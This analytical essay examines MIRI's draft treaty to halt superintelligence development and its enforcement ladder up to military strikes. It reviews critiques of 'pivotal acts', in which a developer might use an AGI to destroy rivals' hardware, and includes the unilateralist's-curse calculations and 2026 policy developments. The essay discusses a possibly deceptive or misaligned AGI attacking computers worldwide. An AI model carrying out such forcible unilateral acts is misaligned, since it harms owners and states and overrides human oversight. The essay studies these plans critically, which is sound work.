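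The council would review the attack afterwards. If it found that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it could respond as it would to any other breach, including by calling for sanctions. Parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the conditions. A non-party has made no such promise, so attacking one would still carry the nuclear risk described in Yudkowsky's essay. A non-party also has no right to start a dispute under the treaty, so it would need a member to complain on its behalf.

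MIRI defends this partly on the grounds that states attack what they consider mortal threats whether or not a treaty allows it. It hopes the short deadlines for disputes will persuade members to wait for a ruling. It also thinks an explicit threat deters better than a vague one, and that writing the threat down makes it possible to add limits. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since a rule that calls for evidence, a public statement and a later review is better than none. But the article also gives each member the others' consent in advance, so it does more than describe what governments would do anyway.

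### Leaving or refusing to join

A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a common formula in arms control. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable all its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards it would still be open to attack if credible evidence showed that it was working on ASI. MIRI says it found no real precedent for withdrawal terms this strict. It wants to avoid repeating what happened with North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons.

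In effect, the ban would still apply to a country that left the organisation or never joined. Under Article I, only parties may own AI chips that could lead to ASI without supervision, or the means to make them. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else. Article XII refers to non-parties violating the treaty's articles, as though they had accepted them. The draft therefore does not rely on every country's consent, though whether this could be lawful or justified is a separate question.

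MIRI presents this partly as an incentive, because a country that joins can keep its chips and use them under supervision. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the November report, also argues that a coalition could succeed without every country joining if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. David Abecassis, a member of the team, recommends thinking of the agreement as a defensive military coalition. That seems more accurate than "treaty", which suggests rules that bind those who sign, because much of the agreement concerns what the signatories will do to others.

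### The version led by the United States and China

The November report keeps most of these articles, including Article XII, but changes who is in charge. It drops the conference in which every party had a vote. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, which could later admit others, and it would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would replace the ISIA, and each council member could veto its decisions.

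The two countries would also supervise everyone else's AI work directly. Anyone training a model above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. A French company would therefore need permission from two foreign governments. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for training above the level normally banned. There would also be limits on how many AI chips the world makes each year, and devices that would let the council switch chips off remotely if it couldn't verify what they were doing.

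MIRI reasons that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that neither is likely to trust an international body with its survival. Each would therefore run its own checks and receive everything the technical body learned. Ordinary members lose most of their influence under this arrangement. In the website draft, a single party can block an amendment, while in the November version the two countries can amend the agreement by themselves and the rest can only send suggestions.

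Requiring consensus also weakens the controls on the two leaders. The whole council must agree to a challenge inspection, so either leader could block one on its own territory. It could apparently also block a finding that it had misused force. Each would still have its intelligence services, and Article XII would still let either attack the other without a vote. If one leader suspected the other of cheating, which is the most dangerous suspicion, MIRI's agreement would therefore let it use force but not compel an inspection that might settle the matter peacefully. In practice, the two would probably rely on threats to leave the agreement or resume the race, and an attack would be an extremely reckless way to enforce it.

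MIRI admits that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this. The report sketches a gradual route, which it calls hypothetical rather than a recommendation. The United States and China might begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Next they would exchange confidential information about their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. They would then test the inspection methods and negotiate the limits before the full agreement began. The website draft, however, advises against taking smaller steps first because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

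Neither of MIRI's 2026 publications on the agreement contains a new plan. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, informally abridges the November text. The abstract in the July 2026 proceedings of an AI safety conference still describes *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as technically sufficient "if implemented today" but lacking the necessary political support.

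### From reporting to military action

The measures below run roughly from mildest to most violent. "Parties" are states that have agreed to the treaty, and "non-parties" are states that have not. Private persons, including companies, have usually not been asked individually to agree, and most of the measures apply to them through their own country's laws.

1. Registering chip clusters and reporting training runs above 10²² FLOP: parties, and private owners and developers in those countries.
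2. Moving clusters to declared sites and accepting continuous inspection: parties and private owners.
3. Obeying the bans on training and research, with penalties for breaches: parties and private persons.
4. Interviews with researchers and monitoring of their employment: private persons.
5. Surveillance by satellites and intelligence services: parties and non-parties, and private persons in both.
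6. Challenge inspections at 24 hours' notice: parties, and private persons at the site.
7. Refusal to sell AI chips and the equipment to make them: non-parties, including former parties, and private buyers there.
8. Orders to accept more monitoring or give up hardware after a breach: parties, and private owners whose hardware it is.
9. Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans: parties in breach, non-parties, and private persons in either.
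10. Sabotage by cyberattack and seizure of chips: parties in breach, non-parties, and private owners in either.
11. Military destruction of data centres and other AI facilities: parties in breach and non-parties, with private persons losing property and possibly their lives.

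## The objections to pivotal acts, one by one

The usual objections to pivotal acts predate MIRI's treaty and were first aimed at companies. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, set out most of them in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). By that April he had heard dozens of people argue that the first company to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down the others. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen told him they meant it. As far as he could tell, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not share their view.

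Critch was concerned with shutting competitors down "forcibly", by which he meant using methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. A company might hack into its competitors' systems and destroy their data, or release tiny robots that wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone. It might flood the media with machine-written campaigns to get competitors closed by legal means. Or it could demonstrate such powers and tell competitors to shut down "or else". This definition of force is broad enough to include propaganda that leads to a lawful vote.

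### The missing step

The argument that Critch kept hearing goes as follows:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to develop weapons against the other projects' hardware. These might be nanotechnology that attacks GPUs, or drones that carry small electromagnetic pulse (EMP) charges, which ruin electronics with a burst of energy.

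Critch accepts the first two steps, except that in the second he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". Most of his case is that somebody may have to stop the unsafe projects, but it needn't be the group that owns the AGI, and they needn't use the AGI to do it. He expects a company to develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and the outsiders could then help get AI regulated. Two months later he developed this alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, though Yudkowsky doubted that it avoided drastic measures.

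Critch is right that the third step doesn't follow from the first two alone. It does follow if one adds that nobody else will stop the other projects in time, which most people who make the argument probably believe. One commenter said, and it seems fair, that they were not committing a fallacy but were much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions.

His forecast about outsiders has partly come true. MIRI found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it expected, though that is still far from a ban.

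Another reader questioned the second step, which Critch had accepted, and suggested that a safe AGI might protect people while the other projects carried on. It might produce vaccines against new viruses, deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, or help rivals make bargains they could trust. The reader later saw a weakness in this idea, because caution takes time and money, so a careful project could lose its lead to a careless one. If the idea did work, nobody would need to stop the other projects, and the case for an enforced halt would also be much weaker.

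### Harm from the plan

Some of the harm Critch describes would begin years before anyone had an AGI. A company that intends to shut down all its competitors has to hire people who like or at least tolerate the idea. Those people will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with institutions they expect to attack. The other institutions will notice and no longer want to work with the company or support it.

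The distrust would also spread inside the company. An attitude of "us against the world" depends on a clear sense of who "us" is, and this weakens as the staff grows and people move to and from other institutions. If a new employee expresses a fairly conventional opinion, colleagues may wonder whether that person will betray the plan.

quila, in *quila's shortform*, replied that a pivotal act needn't involve shutting down anyone's laboratory. A superintelligence would not be limited to the simplest methods, so its owners could choose the kindest act that would save the future, and the one that made the fewest enemies beforehand. This would help if outsiders could check which act the company had chosen. They can't, and a company that planned something much nastier would make the same promise.

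Competitors would also have more reason to race. If one company plans to use its AGI to shut down the others, each of them needs to build AGI first to survive and to apply its own theories of safety. They would learn of the plan as employees changed jobs. They might even fear for their lives, because a raid on their hardware could go wrong and kill people. Critch expects frightened competitors to take more risks.

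A commenter doubted that this would make much difference, since the companies already had more than enough reasons to race. That is plausible if only money and prestige are at stake. But a company that expects an attack may feel that it can't slow down for safety, even though it could if it only expected to lose some customers.

Critch thinks that if the company did get its AGI, it would be hard to stop the staff from acting rashly. They would have waited years to "finally make a difference", and competitors might soon be able to shut them down or defend themselves, so spending another month checking the AI could start to seem more dangerous than acting.

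Another commenter agreed that a rushed act would be very dangerous, but thought the developers could handle this with an ordinary calculation, comparing the risk that their own AI was misaligned with the risk that someone else would build a misaligned one while they waited. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect a systematic bias in such calculations. There is at least one reason, which is that the people judging the AI's safety would be the same people who had built it and had joined the company in order to use it.

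The same commenter didn't want anyone to found a company to perform a pivotal act. They suggested a weaker norm, that good people who happen to end up with an AI that could perform one should do it. This would avoid much of the trouble with hiring. It would do less to reduce fear, since competitors would know that the staff of almost any leading company would think of themselves as the good people.

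### Harm from the act

Critch regards breaking into other people's property to destroy their hardware as risky and threatening in itself. A simpler objection, apart from the consequences, is that the owners of the chips may have broken no law and never agreed to let a competitor decide what they are allowed to build. Many would also be in other countries, and one commenter on a later essay pointed out that any country affected by even the smallest of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts would consider it an act of war.

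Using an AGI makes this worse, because the AGI could be deceptive, or misaligned in a way nobody understands. The three-step argument assumes that the developers have aligned it well enough to believe they can safely give it instructions. They could be wrong, and they would find out while it was attacking computers all over the world. Critch's objection applies whether the AGI carries out the attack or only prescribes it, so having human soldiers follow a plan the AGI wrote would not avoid the objection.

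### Whose judgement, and whose values

Many people first object that a few developers would be deciding everyone else's future. Nate Soares replied to this in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (October 2022). He would prefer that a competent worldwide collaboration manage the arrival of AGI, but he thinks none exists and that committees design things badly. He concludes that preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it.

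But Soares agrees that it would be wrong for a small group to decide directly how the future goes. If the Romans had been able to fix their morals in place forever, we would still be living with the result, and he sees no reason to think that our morals are final. So he thinks the developers should first make sure that nobody can destroy the world with AGI, and then hand over the larger question of what to do with the future to some process that leaves room for moral progress.

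He feels fairly good about the second part if people survive the first, because they would no longer be in a hurry and alignment researchers have already thought a good deal about how to hand the decision over. He also expects that anyone sane and competent enough to solve alignment would probably want to give the decision away, and says all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to work out how. This is rather weak evidence, since none of them has had that power yet.

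One commenter objected that no process for letting people's values develop is neutral. There are many such processes, most of them bad, and whoever picks a good one will rely on their own values. The commenter didn't mind this but thought Soares shouldn't pretend otherwise. A defender of the essay answered that Soares only wanted developers not to favour their own present values over other people's, or over what people might come to value later. This answers the charge that the goal is impossible fairly well, but it still leaves a few developers to choose the process, and other people would reasonably want a say in that.

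Someone else asked why a small group shouldn't decide, as long as it decided well. They gave the end of slavery, the end of smallpox and the moon landing as wise steps that did not look much like worldwide collaborations. Smallpox is a poor example, because the World Health Organization coordinated the campaign and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it. Deciding well would answer the objection that the group might choose badly, but not the objection that people are entitled to a part in decisions that affect them this much.

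A different commenter was more worried about the power itself, arguing that most groups that seized power while promising to look after everyone have abused it horribly. The commenter knew of no person or group they would trust to give up absolute power. They also doubted that well-meaning scientists would make the final decisions, since governments and others would have a strong incentive to steal or seize the technology before it was ready. Soares's essay offers much less of an answer to these objections. He explains why good people would want to hand over the decision about the long-term future, but not what would make them do it, or what anyone could do if they refused.

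In a related discussion, someone who shared Soares's view compared the developers to a fire department, which puts out a fire before asking everyone's opinion. The comparison works for urgency, but a town usually sets up its fire department, pays for it and decides what it may do long before there is a fire. A developer who destroyed everyone's chips would be more like a neighbour who blew up the surrounding houses to stop a fire from spreading. The neighbour might be right about the fire, but the people in those houses could still object that nobody had given the neighbour the authority to do this.

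### Idea A and Idea B

Despite these objections, Critch thinks destroying AI hardware is sometimes acceptable. He distinguishes two ideas, A for "alright" and B for "bad". Idea A is that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware and use them in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or an irresponsible country developing one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear EMPs that people could deploy quickly and widely. Idea B is that AGI developers should be the ones who plan to build these weapons.

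He accepts Idea A because a weapon that only damages electronics is much nicer than explosives or a brainwashing campaign. He suspects that well-meaning people come to Idea B for the same reason. Most of his objections to Idea B are given above.

Critch, one of the main critics of pivotal acts, was willing in 2022 to have someone destroy a country's AI hardware without its consent. The Protective Actions in MIRI's draft treaty would allow something similar. But Critch was thinking of emergencies, whereas the draft could allow an attack over a single unauthorised training run. He also doesn't specify who would act for humanity or who would decide that an emergency had begun. Under Idea A, that could be the UN Security Council by vote or one president alone.

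### "This is the UN's job"

The main reply to Critch is that there may be nobody willing to carry out Idea A. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argued that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who talk about pivotal acts, the commenter said, usually have in mind a world like the present one, where they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. Saying "this is the UN's job" does little good if they have no way to make the UN care.

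Others made the same point with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to study them. One commenter noted that the world had not banned it, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and frightening demonstrations. A ban should be much easier there than in AI, since everyone knows what a plague looks like and far less money is at stake. A year later the same commenter admitted that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research than this argument suggested.

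Yudkowsky called Idea A "obviously impossible in real life" and suggested that Critch start by getting gain-of-function research banned. Critch replied that, as an outside observer, he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but that he didn't think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive.

The commenter who raised gain-of-function research also thought Critch's comparison was incomplete, because Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without showing that they were worse than the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. The commenter thought a single developer was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that people who reason this way look at the act and forget the years of intention that must come before it. Both have a point, but neither gave an estimate that others could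 check.

This reply argues for putting up with the objections to pivotal acts without refuting them, and its strength depends on how hopeless the alternative is. Even the commenter who made the remark about the UN agreed that advocating aggressive unilateral action was harmful. Supporters of an enforced halt also can't consistently use this reply, since their own plan needs governments to agree.

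One participant proposed that a developer build a safe AGI and try to persuade governments to adopt Idea A, keeping Idea B in reserve in case they refused. Even someone who found this reasonable noted that it could easily amount to Idea B, because the developer would decide when persuasion had failed. To make governments listen, the developer might also have to demonstrate something so powerful that they took it as a threat, and Critch's original list of forcible methods included threats.

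### What each objection depends on

Critch originally wrote that he hoped for "legitimate" global regulation, and a reader objected to the word. The reader gave the example of a COVID test developed in 2020. Critics might have said that it didn't work, that it had side effects or that the regulator hadn't approved it. Calling it "not legitimate" would have blurred these complaints together, as if each implied the others. Critch agreed and changed his text to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

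People who call a pivotal act illegitimate can also mean several things. The table sorts the objections by the feature of the act each mainly depends on. The last column gives the predicted result if states took the AI developer's place and nothing else changed.

| Objection | Mainly depends on | Would a change of actor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other institutions stop trusting the group | How the decision is made | Only if the states also decide openly and by agreement |
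| Members of the group stop trusting one another | Who acts | Mostly, since armies and police forces already manage people who may have to use force |
| The group acts rashly once it has the power | How the decision is made | Only if more people have to consent first |
| Competitors race to get there first | Who acts | Between companies, yes, but states might race one another |
| Competitors fear for their safety | Who is coerced | No, though different people would be afraid |
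| The act violates property | Who is coerced | Perhaps for owners subject to the state's own laws, but not for those abroad |
| The AI may be misaligned | What tool is used | No |
| One group imposes its judgement on everyone | How the decision is made | Only as far as the people affected have a say |
| One group's values shape the long-term future | What power remains | No |
| The group keeps its power | What power remains | No |

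If this sorting is right, changing the actor would by itself remove few of the objections, although Critch headed one part of his essay "It Matters Who Does Things". Suppose an intelligence agency secretly used a superhuman AI to destroy every AI chip outside its own country. The agency would have no product to sell, and its staff would be used to secrecy, so the commercial race and some of the trouble inside the organisation should disappear. Almost all the other objections would remain. Foreign governments would probably fear the agency more than a company, and it would be even harder to make the agency give up its power.

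MIRI's treaty would change more than who acts. Governments would enforce it with ordinary weapons, which should remove the objection about a misaligned AI, as long as they didn't let a powerful AI plan the enforcement. Among the countries that signed, the treaty should also weaken the objections about trust, haste and imposed judgement, though much less in the version where the United States and China make the decisions. For companies in those countries, the strength of the property objection depends on whether lawful force by a state differs morally from private force. The treaty should do least to answer the objections about countries that never agreed to it and about the power its enforcers would hold afterwards.

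## Replacing one decider with many

Critch objected to one actor changing humanity's course alone, not to the change itself. In June 2022, two months after his criticism of pivotal acts, he published *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which separates the result from the way people bring it about. A pivotal outcome is a change large enough to put humanity on a safe path. He calls it a pivotal act if a single person, institution or AI system causes it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each carry out part of it.

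### The AI immune system

Critch's example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear EMP emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, some companies might design and build the emitters while governments installed them in their own countries. Critch admits that the example needs much more detail, and asks readers to assume that the system would work.

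He thinks a process is safer because the change can come gradually instead of all at once. He also thinks it is easier, despite the extra work of getting so many people to cooperate, because it wouldn't keep raising alarm about one group planning to change the world drastically on its own. Nor would it require staffing a lab with AGI developers who think like "villains", a term he borrowed from another researcher. The head of a company would have reason to fear such people too, since an employee willing to wreck competitors' property for the greater good might steal a copy of the AGI and use it against the company head.

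One commenter noted that a "safer" plan can mean one less likely to cause a disaster or one less likely to be followed by a disaster. A process with so many participants that it never finishes is safer only in the first sense, and the commenter feared that extra steps would slow down the most careful developers while careless ones carried on. Another commenter thought that talk of pivotal acts makes people overlook small changes that add up, such as getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Who is right depends largely on how much time is left, which Critch's post doesn't try to estimate.

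### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied in the comments with hostile questions. He asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters and explain how it would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence it would inflict on countries that refused monitoring, whether AI drones would kill political leaders who resisted, and how anyone could be sure that the dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. In his view, Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague, and nobody could tell whether it was milder until Critch filled in the details.

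Other commenters raised more practical problems. One suspected that a non-nuclear EMP emitter would in practice be a missile with an ordinary explosive warhead, so every false alarm would launch a missile. If the emitters were American and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia, the system might fire into a country that had never agreed to it. Another argued that software able to recognise rogue AI worldwide would have to be very complex, so a sufficiently clever AI could hack it.

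Yudkowsky was somewhat unfair to Critch, because nobody needs a world dictatorship if every government installs the emitters on its own territory. But Critch doesn't explain what happens when a government refuses, and a network with gaps would be little use against a danger that could start anywhere.

Yudkowsky's answer also resembles the claim critics can now make against his own treaty, that it is a pivotal act in disguise. Nine months after writing that answer, he called for a worldwide moratorium that states would enforce with airstrikes. A critic could ask him almost the same questions about who would watch the computers, what would happen to countries that refused, and what would keep the watchers friendly. By his standard, MIRI's draft is much less vague than Critch's sketch, because it specifies the inspectors, the thresholds and the kinds of attack. It also demands less than he accused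 Critch of wanting, since inspectors would monitor clusters of AI chips, not every computer, and the draft creates no world government. But it still includes force against countries that refuse, which he had treated in 2022 as unavoidable in any such plan.

This doesn't make him inconsistent. He argued in 2022 that anything capable of stopping rogue AI everywhere would be frightening, but he never said that this made it wrong. A critic of the treaty can quote the comment to show that he regards such plans as coercive, but needs another argument to show that the coercion is unjustified.

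### Whether the treaty is a process

National agencies, police forces, intelligence services and an international secretariat would each carry out part of the treaty, but they would all follow one text and the decisions of one council. Critch instead imagined states and companies acting separately. The draft on the book's website is still fairly close to his idea because its council would include members from every region. MIRI's November version is further away because everything important would need the approval of the United States and China.

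The website draft does badly on piecemeal change because its main controls would start within months and it rejects smaller first steps. If part of the plan turned out to be a mistake, nearly every country would make that mistake at once. The November report's gradual route, which MIRI sketches but doesn't recommend, fits Critch's criteria much better.

The treaty should cause less sudden alarm than a pivotal act, since governments would negotiate it openly. A government that planned to stay out would still have plenty to fear, and advance notice would only give it more time to prepare.

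### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a more exact argument for spreading a decision among many people. In its hypothetical example, twenty countries can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the world's average temperature drops by almost a degree.

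A harmful act can go ahead even if no actor is selfish or biased. In the paper's model, an act has some true value, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each actor estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether anyone acts therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be further above the true value when there are more actors. If *N* actors each have an independent probability *p* of wrongly favouring a harmful act, the chance that at least one of them carries it out is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

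Suppose that ten developers could each melt the world's GPUs, that doing so would be a disaster, and that each independently has a 10% chance of thinking it a good idea. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so at least one acts about 65% of the time. If the act needed six votes, a majority would wrongly approve it only about 0.015% of the time.

Voting can also prevent a necessary act. Suppose instead that the act is needed, and that each developer has a 60% chance of recognising this. If at least six of the ten must agree, the group acts 63% of the time. If all ten must agree, it acts only 0.6% of the time. The table includes two other rules for comparison.

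| Who has to favour the act | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead, if each is wrong 10% of the time | Chance that a needed act goes ahead, if each is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 65% | 99.99% |
| One particular actor | 10% | 60% |
| Two particular actors, together | 1% | 36% |
| At least six of the ten | 0.015% | 63% |
| All ten | One in ten billion | 0.6% |

A majority does better than one particular actor in both columns, which is the main attraction of voting. Unanimity prevents almost every harmful act but also nearly every useful one. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides. Their example is the Norse goddess Hel, who promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

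The figures also help explain why people who expect extinction are impatient with voting. If wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act were equally bad, letting anyone act would be better than requiring six votes only if the act was at least 64% likely to be needed. If failing to act were ten times worse, a likelihood of about 15% would be enough. But a failed attempt to melt the GPUs with a misaligned AI could also kill everyone, which would make the two mistakes about equally bad again. Whoever is deciding must also estimate this likelihood, and the curse is a reason to distrust the estimate of the person most eager to act.

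### Ways to lift the curse

The paper proposes a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become reluctant enough to offset the bias toward acting. They might share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. Even people who can't communicate could ask themselves how much weight their evidence would deserve if everyone else had considered the question and decided against acting. In one version of the model, each of four actors should act only if they estimate a benefit at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

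Scientists have restrained themselves without an enforcer before. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines. But it lasted less than a year, and a halt to AI development would require much more of companies and governments, which have far more to lose.

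Deferring to national law doesn't always help. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country decides for itself whether to allow something that affects the whole world, the curse reappears between countries, and the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow it. This is a serious argument for an international agreement on AI rather than separate national rules, at least for those who accept that the danger crosses borders.

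The paper also acknowledges that history may not favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong contributor added Stanislav Petrov, Harriet Tubman and others who did good by defying the people around them. The contributor thought that loyalty, fear of punishment and ordinary conformity already hold people back more than enough. A commenter replied that this could be true until someone invented something that ended everything.

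I think the commenter's distinction is the important one here.

Ellsberg published documents and Tubman helped people escape from slavery. Neither forced an irreversible change on the whole world, so their success is weak evidence for letting a developer try to force one.

### When ten votes are really one or two

The advantage of voting depends on people making their mistakes independently. Another commenter on the LessWrong post described a population in which 90% take their opinions from the same guru. Anything the guru favours wins a large majority, but that majority reflects only the guru's judgement.

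Governments deciding whether a secret data centre was training a dangerous AI would probably rely on the same few satellites, companies and experts. If a misleading intelligence report convinces all ten governments in 5% of cases, a wrong majority forms at least 5% of the time, over 300 times as often as in the first example. Powerful allies cause a similar problem. If five smaller countries always vote with the United States, those six votes form a majority, and the chance of a wrong decision rises to 10%, the same as if the United States had decided alone.

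In MIRI's November version, the United States and China effectively decide. If their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the chance of a wrong action to 1%, but they would take a necessary action only 36% of the time. The model also assumes that everyone is acting for the common good. The two countries might both favour a rule because it keeps other countries behind them, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence that the rule is good for anyone else.

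Bostrom and colleagues also question giving votes only to those capable of acting. Some of those excluded may lack the ability because they thought the project unwise and never pursued it, so the vote would favour enthusiasts. In some cases it may also be morally better to give everyone affected a vote. Both points count against letting the two leaders in AI decide for the rest of the world.

The treaty also leaves its most dangerous decision open to the unilateralist's curse, since any single party may attack a data centre without a vote. If ten parties had the means to attack, and each had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmless site for a fatal project, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one was ready to attack. Knowing that the council would later review an attack should make some of them hesitate. Requiring a vote first would fix much of this, but it would delay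 action and sometimes prevent it.

Supporters of a halt can reply that building ASI is itself a unilateral gamble. A company that builds it risks everyone's life based on its own estimate, and if ten companies could build it, the most optimistic would probably go first. The situation is worse than in the model because the companies also expect to make money. Leaving them alone therefore isn't neutral, since it lets any one of them decide for everyone.

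This is a strong argument for deciding collectively whether anyone may build ASI. It is a much weaker defence of one country or company acting alone to stop the others, because that would be another gamble by a single actor. The argument also depends on the danger being real, which many people still doubt.

### The position in late 2026

By early December 2026, parts of a process involving many parties to slow AI down existed, but no parts of one to halt it. The broadest support came from inside the industry. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter. A later copy of the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the American government to support an international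 effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the option to buy time, but they do not ask anyone to use it.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning the race. People made much the same objection to pivotal acts, though Amodei was proposing rules rather than an attack.

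Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed legislation. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he wants regulators to have the power to block the training of models that pass certain thresholds without matching safeguards. He also proposes a 60-to-90-day wait to stop a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic has postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks. But according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would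 show whether he objects to the halt itself or only to the difficulty of getting everyone to join.

Governments have moved more slowly. After a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't imply that the talks will cover ASI in MIRI's sense. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* expected the two countries to notify each other of incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers, but not to agree on comprehensive rules. One former American official thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would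 allow.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. These promises are useful, but neither requires anyone to stop training a more capable model.

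On the same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to control or stifle the technology, though he added that it had some bad elements that needed careful management (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). His main domestic measure is an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which he and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary, and the companies police themselves.

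Going further has some support in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. An American law would bind only one country, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind and argues that the United States could slow down alone without necessarily losing its lead, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. A country that restrains its own companies imposes little on anyone else, so such unilateral action avoids most of the objections to pivotal acts. But it would not stop a determined Chinese project, so it would not be a global halt.

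IGP (2026), a group that studies internet governance, doubts that an effective moratorium is possible. It argues that every government and every firm in the computer industry would have to comply, that each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and that nobody could enforce the rules against a sufficiently powerful state. It thinks better inspection methods wouldn't solve this, because the hard part is getting rival states to commit. Events in 2026 mostly support that last point. The US and China have agreed to talk about accidents, but Trump opposes the kind of international control that MIRI's treaty would require of its two most important members.

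## Whether lawful state force differs from private force

If governments agreed to a halt, it would be enforced by police, inspectors and, as a last resort, soldiers, rather than by a company and its AI as in a pivotal act. Someone who lost a data centre might reasonably ask why it matters whether the state or a company was responsible. Yudkowsky addresses this question in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which opens with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. If you don't pay, the state fines you, then jails you, and shoots you if you try to escape.

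Yudkowsky still agrees that law rests on violence, but no longer concludes that a government is morally the same as a gang of bandits. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Every law, including a ban on ASI, depends on force in the end.
2. In a well-run country, people can predict the state's force and avoid it by obeying. It comes from a short list of sources, such as the country and the city, whose rules even a fairly dull person can learn.
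3. For the people who live under the rules, this is a real moral difference from banditry, even when the rules are bad.
4. A ban on ASI achieves nothing unless it works everywhere.
5. Only universal and reliable force, which falls on people who break a known rule, could make it work everywhere. Scattered private violence could not.
6. Governments should therefore impose the ban by law, and nobody should add private violence, which would frighten people without stopping anything.

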